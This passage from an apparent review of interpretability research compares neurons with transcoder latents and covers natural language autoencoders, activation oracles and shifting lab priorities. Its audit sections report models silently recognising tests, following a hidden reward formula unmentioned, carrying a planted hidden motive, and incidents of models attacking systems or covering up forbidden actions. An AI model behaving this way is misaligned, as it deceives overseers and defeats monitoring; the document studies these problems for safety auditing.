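| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Matching latents account for so many activations because, on average, they fire more than ten times as often as the others. At the same depth in the other open transcoders, they accounted for 38 to 65% of activations. But the figure depends heavily on training, and it was only 13 to 25% in the TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

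Latents that match a neuron also recur far more reliably across training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of these TopK transcoders with different random seeds. At a width of about 32,000, roughly 94% of the latents that matched a neuron recurred in the other run, compared with 9% of the rest. At a width of 1 million, the figures were about 91% and 1%. The widest pair shared only 22,000 latents, close to the number of signed neurons in the layer.

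Many of the other TopK latents had barely moved from their random starting directions, but most live latents in JumpReLU transcoders had moved considerably. The case that non-matching latents are arbitrary is therefore strongest for TopK.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then checked which latents capture how the MLP layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. They compared the transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix that describes these changes, with the layer's. The cosine similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the matching latents alone, and 0.05 for the rest.

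### Better outputs from worse reconstructions

If neurons are good units, a model should work with only its strongest neurons active. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept between 32 and 128 signed neurons per layer on each token. This alone worked badly, and on Gemma 3 4B the FVU was above 1, worse than always guessing the mean. They then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output y:

ŷ = Wy + b

With this correction, the language model's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original predictions than they did with transcoders, although the FVU was still considerably higher.

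The two measures can disagree because FVU counts errors in every direction, including directions that later layers ignore. Suppose later layers use only the first of two output directions. A replacement with errors of 0 and 3 then has a larger squared error (9) than one with errors of 1 and 1 (2), but only the second replacement affects the prediction. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. Adding further terms to their correction lowered the FVU without improving the predictions, which supports this conclusion.

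The comparison favours neurons in one respect, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly on the language model's final output, unlike ordinary transcoders. A fairer test would give transcoders the same correction. In attribution graphs, transcoders from Gemma Scope 2 still had higher replacement scores than neurons with 10 to 100 active units per token.

### What dictionaries still add

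Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons and transcoders on the 113 probing tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. Neurons did at least as well on average in all eight language models. Transcoders did better only on tasks that involved detecting two-word phrases, so they built a test with 1,500 such phrases, including "social security" and "prime factors".

Neurons also scored well on this test, with a mean AUC of 0.988 for Gemma 3 4B. But the text that most strongly activated each chosen unit contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder latents and practically none of the neurons. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. A probe can evidently detect a phrase through a neuron that mainly responds to something else, which makes the neurons' good results on the other tasks less convincing too.

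Transcoders can also separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons in layer 22 that mix meanings. Transcoder latents combine two to four neurons into units that represent the colour more cleanly. The researchers are unsure whether the model itself represents such latents as features.

Latents match neurons poorly in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, latents that match a neuron account for almost no activations in the first layers, but over 50% around the middle. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, though initialisation and training also affect the matches.

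Weak activations remain a problem in later layers. In another test, a judge model was given ten texts for each of two units and had to match another text to the right unit. The judge did about as well with neurons as with latents when the texts came from the units' strongest activations, but clearly worse with neurons when the texts came from the whole activation range. Cammarata considers most weak activations extensions of a neuron's main function. That may be true of the Titanic neuron, but the test suggests that weak activations are generally harder to tell apart.

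Most public SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, which would still be hard to interpret if individual neurons were readable. The 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B contain about 348,000 neurons, which all write to the same 2,560 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap even if each neuron has a single function. To find out what the residual stream contains at one layer, an analyst would still have to separate those directions with a dictionary or some other method.

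### Training the network to be readable

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers took a different approach by training small transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, they removed every part of the model that the task didn't require. The remaining circuits were small, and a person could describe the roles of many of their neurons.

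Bricken and colleagues had tried unsuccessfully to redesign the model by limiting how many neurons could fire at once, whereas OpenAI restricted the connections between neurons. Sparser weights made the models less capable, and the team struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The method also applies to new models rather than those already in use, although OpenAI reported early attempts to link sparse models to existing ones.

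## Describing activations in text, and changed priorities at the laboratories

Neurons, latents and the parts of a decomposed weight matrix all come without labels, so someone has to work out what each one represents. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that turns an activation directly into a written description. By the end of that year, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had announced that their interpretability teams no longer prioritized explaining whole models piece by piece.

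### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which compresses an activation into text and rebuilds the activation from that text. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this description. It has the original model's layers up to the one the activation came from, and a learned linear map turns its activation on the last token into the reconstruction x̂.

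The training loss is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², as in an SAE. Training the two copies together from the start didn't work well, because the verbaliser had never seen an activation in place of a token and wrote nonsense. The team therefore added a preparatory stage:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text, each cut off at a random point, and summarises what a language model would have to keep in mind to predict the next words.
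2. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation at the cut-off, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary. This gives an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4.
3. The verbaliser then describes new activations, with no summaries to imitate, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild them.
4. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The verbaliser can't learn from the error in the same way, because each token it writes is a discrete choice. Reinforcement learning instead makes descriptions that led to a low error more likely, while a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

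Repeating the last two steps raised explained variance to between 0.6 and 0.8.

An NLA keeps the SAE's reconstruction objective, but drops the fixed dictionary and the sparse code.

| | SAE | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Reconstruct the activation | Reconstruct the activation |
| Code | A few active latents from a fixed dictionary | Free text |
| Encoder | One matrix and a sparsity rule | A full language model |
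| Decoder | Weighted sum of fixed directions | Part of a language model and a linear map |
| Source of descriptions | Someone interprets each latent after training | The code is the description |

Free text can express ideas for which a dictionary has no latent, and a language model may extract information that an SAE's simple encoder misses. But an analyst can't tell which part of the activation led to a particular phrase. The verbaliser may also infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and an SAE's encoder is too simple to do this.

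### Checking the descriptions

Reconstruction is only a proxy metric for NLAs too, because the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code. In some early runs without the preparatory stage, the text became garbled even as explained variance rose. To test the final NLAs for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. Explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

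They also tested whether the descriptions contained facts that the activations should represent. Scores on five such tests improved during training for NLAs on three Claude models, though some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The gains show that training makes descriptions more informative, but they don't show that an NLA is the best way to get the information, because a language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests.

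The main fault of NLAs is that they state false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme of a text were more often correct than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Removing true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, so more training may not solve the problem.

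These checks cover only claims about the text the model was reading. An auditor is usually more interested in claims about what the model inferred or intended, and there is no text to check those against.

### What NLAs found in audits

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the model answered in Russian, the NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. This led the team to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found examples with the prompt translated into English but the response left in the original language. The team needed the NLA only for a lead, because they could confirm the explanation in the training data.

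Another test checked whether the descriptions capture something that affects behaviour. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This produced odd answers much more often than adding a random vector did. But a random vector is a weak control, and the original behaviour was so fragile that the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

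NLAs may also show when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. This matters because the model may behave differently in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those Opus never mentioned a test in its output. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test moved the rate in the expected direction.

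The rate is useful for comparing evaluations, but it isn't the probability that the model recognised a test. It depends on how many tokens are sampled, and in a blackmail evaluation it was lower than the share of responses in which Opus openly mentioned a test.

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game did not settle how much SAEs add to other techniques. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to answering that question by having an AI agent investigate the same model with different sets of tools. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text, which excluded the invented research paper that had taught the model about supposed flaws in reward models.

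Agents with the NLA could discover the model's hidden motive without seeing any of its training data. The SAE didn't reliably improve the success rate in any configuration. It revealed latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model flaws that connected them.

This is good evidence that NLAs can be more useful than SAEs for this kind of audit, but the comparison favoured the NLA because its two language models began as copies of the audited model, which had already learned from the invented paper. The SAE didn't have this advantage, and in an earlier Anthropic study, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the relevant documents. The choice of layer also mattered, because an NLA trained on a later layer didn't reveal the connecting idea. When agents could search the pretraining data alone, they found the invented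 paper almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help.

NLAs also require a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so it is impractical to describe every token in a conversation of more than about 10,000 tokens. SAEs and probes take much less computation to run, so they are better suited to monitoring large amounts of text.

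### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

An activation oracle is a language model that answers a researcher's questions about an activation, such as whether it shows the model treating its prompt as a test. Researchers train the oracle on activations for which they already know the answers, for example because a system prompt set the model's task. Oracles are convenient for specific questions, but a question can also prompt a plausible guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple wording changes shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. Starting from a trained verbaliser improved the oracles, although simpler preparation that used less compute often worked about as well.

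The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons, builds on the older logit lens. The logit lens takes an activation from the middle of a model and applies the matrix that normally turns the final activation into scores for the next token. This ignores what the remaining layers would do, while the J-lens takes their average effect into account.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

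Google DeepMind lowered the priority of SAE research after its experiments of March 2025. On 1 December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced the team's broader shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI turns out well.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes measuring progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models and which stand in for a later safety problem. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail. It still welcomes exploratory research, but with a time limit and a proxy task to validate the result. Under this policy, researchers need a reason to train an SAE, whereas in 2024 they often started with one.

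Part of the reason was doubt about the original goal. According to the introduction to Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, Nanda saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda also named Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence.

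Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on TopK SAEs, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits, including those in OpenAI's sparse transformers. A comment on the Google DeepMind post objects that people can rarely predict how a major breakthrough will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would change.

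*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both sides are partly right. It agrees with Google DeepMind that research should be grounded in how models behave, and presents Predictive Concept Decoders, a kind of activation oracle that must base its answers on a sparse set of learned concepts. This brings back the sparse code that NLAs drop.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, another critique, argues that comparing interpretability with methods that need fewer resources will lead researchers to favour whatever performs best and neglect understanding. The post says that NLAs fail by both standards, because nobody can trace a description to part of an activation, and the verbaliser can invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems. But invented thoughts matter less when an auditor can check the result by other means, as with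 the faulty translations, than when a monitor has only the description.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In 2023, Anthropic's researchers expected much of the remaining work on dictionaries to be a matter of engineering and scale. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team had mainly focused on breaking models down into interpretable components and explaining how these interact, but that over the previous year it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

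One reason is that developers may soon learn less from reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and this often depends on knowing what the model was responding to when it acted.

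The update also reflects which methods have worked. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already monitors deployed models partly with such tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### SAEs as one tool among several

Anthropic kept using SAEs as its priorities changed. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, the report on the model's testing and safety, researchers compared contrasting prompts to find groups of relevant latents. They also use latents to monitor conversations for signs of distress or test awareness, and to build attribution graphs. In one case, an NLA's output suggested that Opus had ignored a calculator's wrong answer of 492 because it had already worked out 491 itself. In an attribution graph, latents for numbers ending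 in 91 outweighed those for numbers ending in 92, which supported this explanation.

The main practical difficulty is the number of latents to read. If 50 latents are active on each token, a 500-token response produces 25,000 activations, and many of them concern grammar or individual words. In June 2026, Anthropic described turn-averaged SAEs as a possible solution. Kevin Der and others in its fellowship programme averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in a conversational turn and trained an SAE to reconstruct the average. An analyst then reads only one set of active latents per turn.

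A turn-averaged SAE and an ordinary one were trained on the same layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation, the model wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two SAEs on a larger set of turns. It chose the turn-averaged latents as the better complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to identify the right turn out of ten from the latents alone, it succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-averaged SAE and 95% with the ordinary one. Ordinary latents often correspond to particular words or phrases, which makes a turn easy to recognise even when they describe poorly what happened in it.
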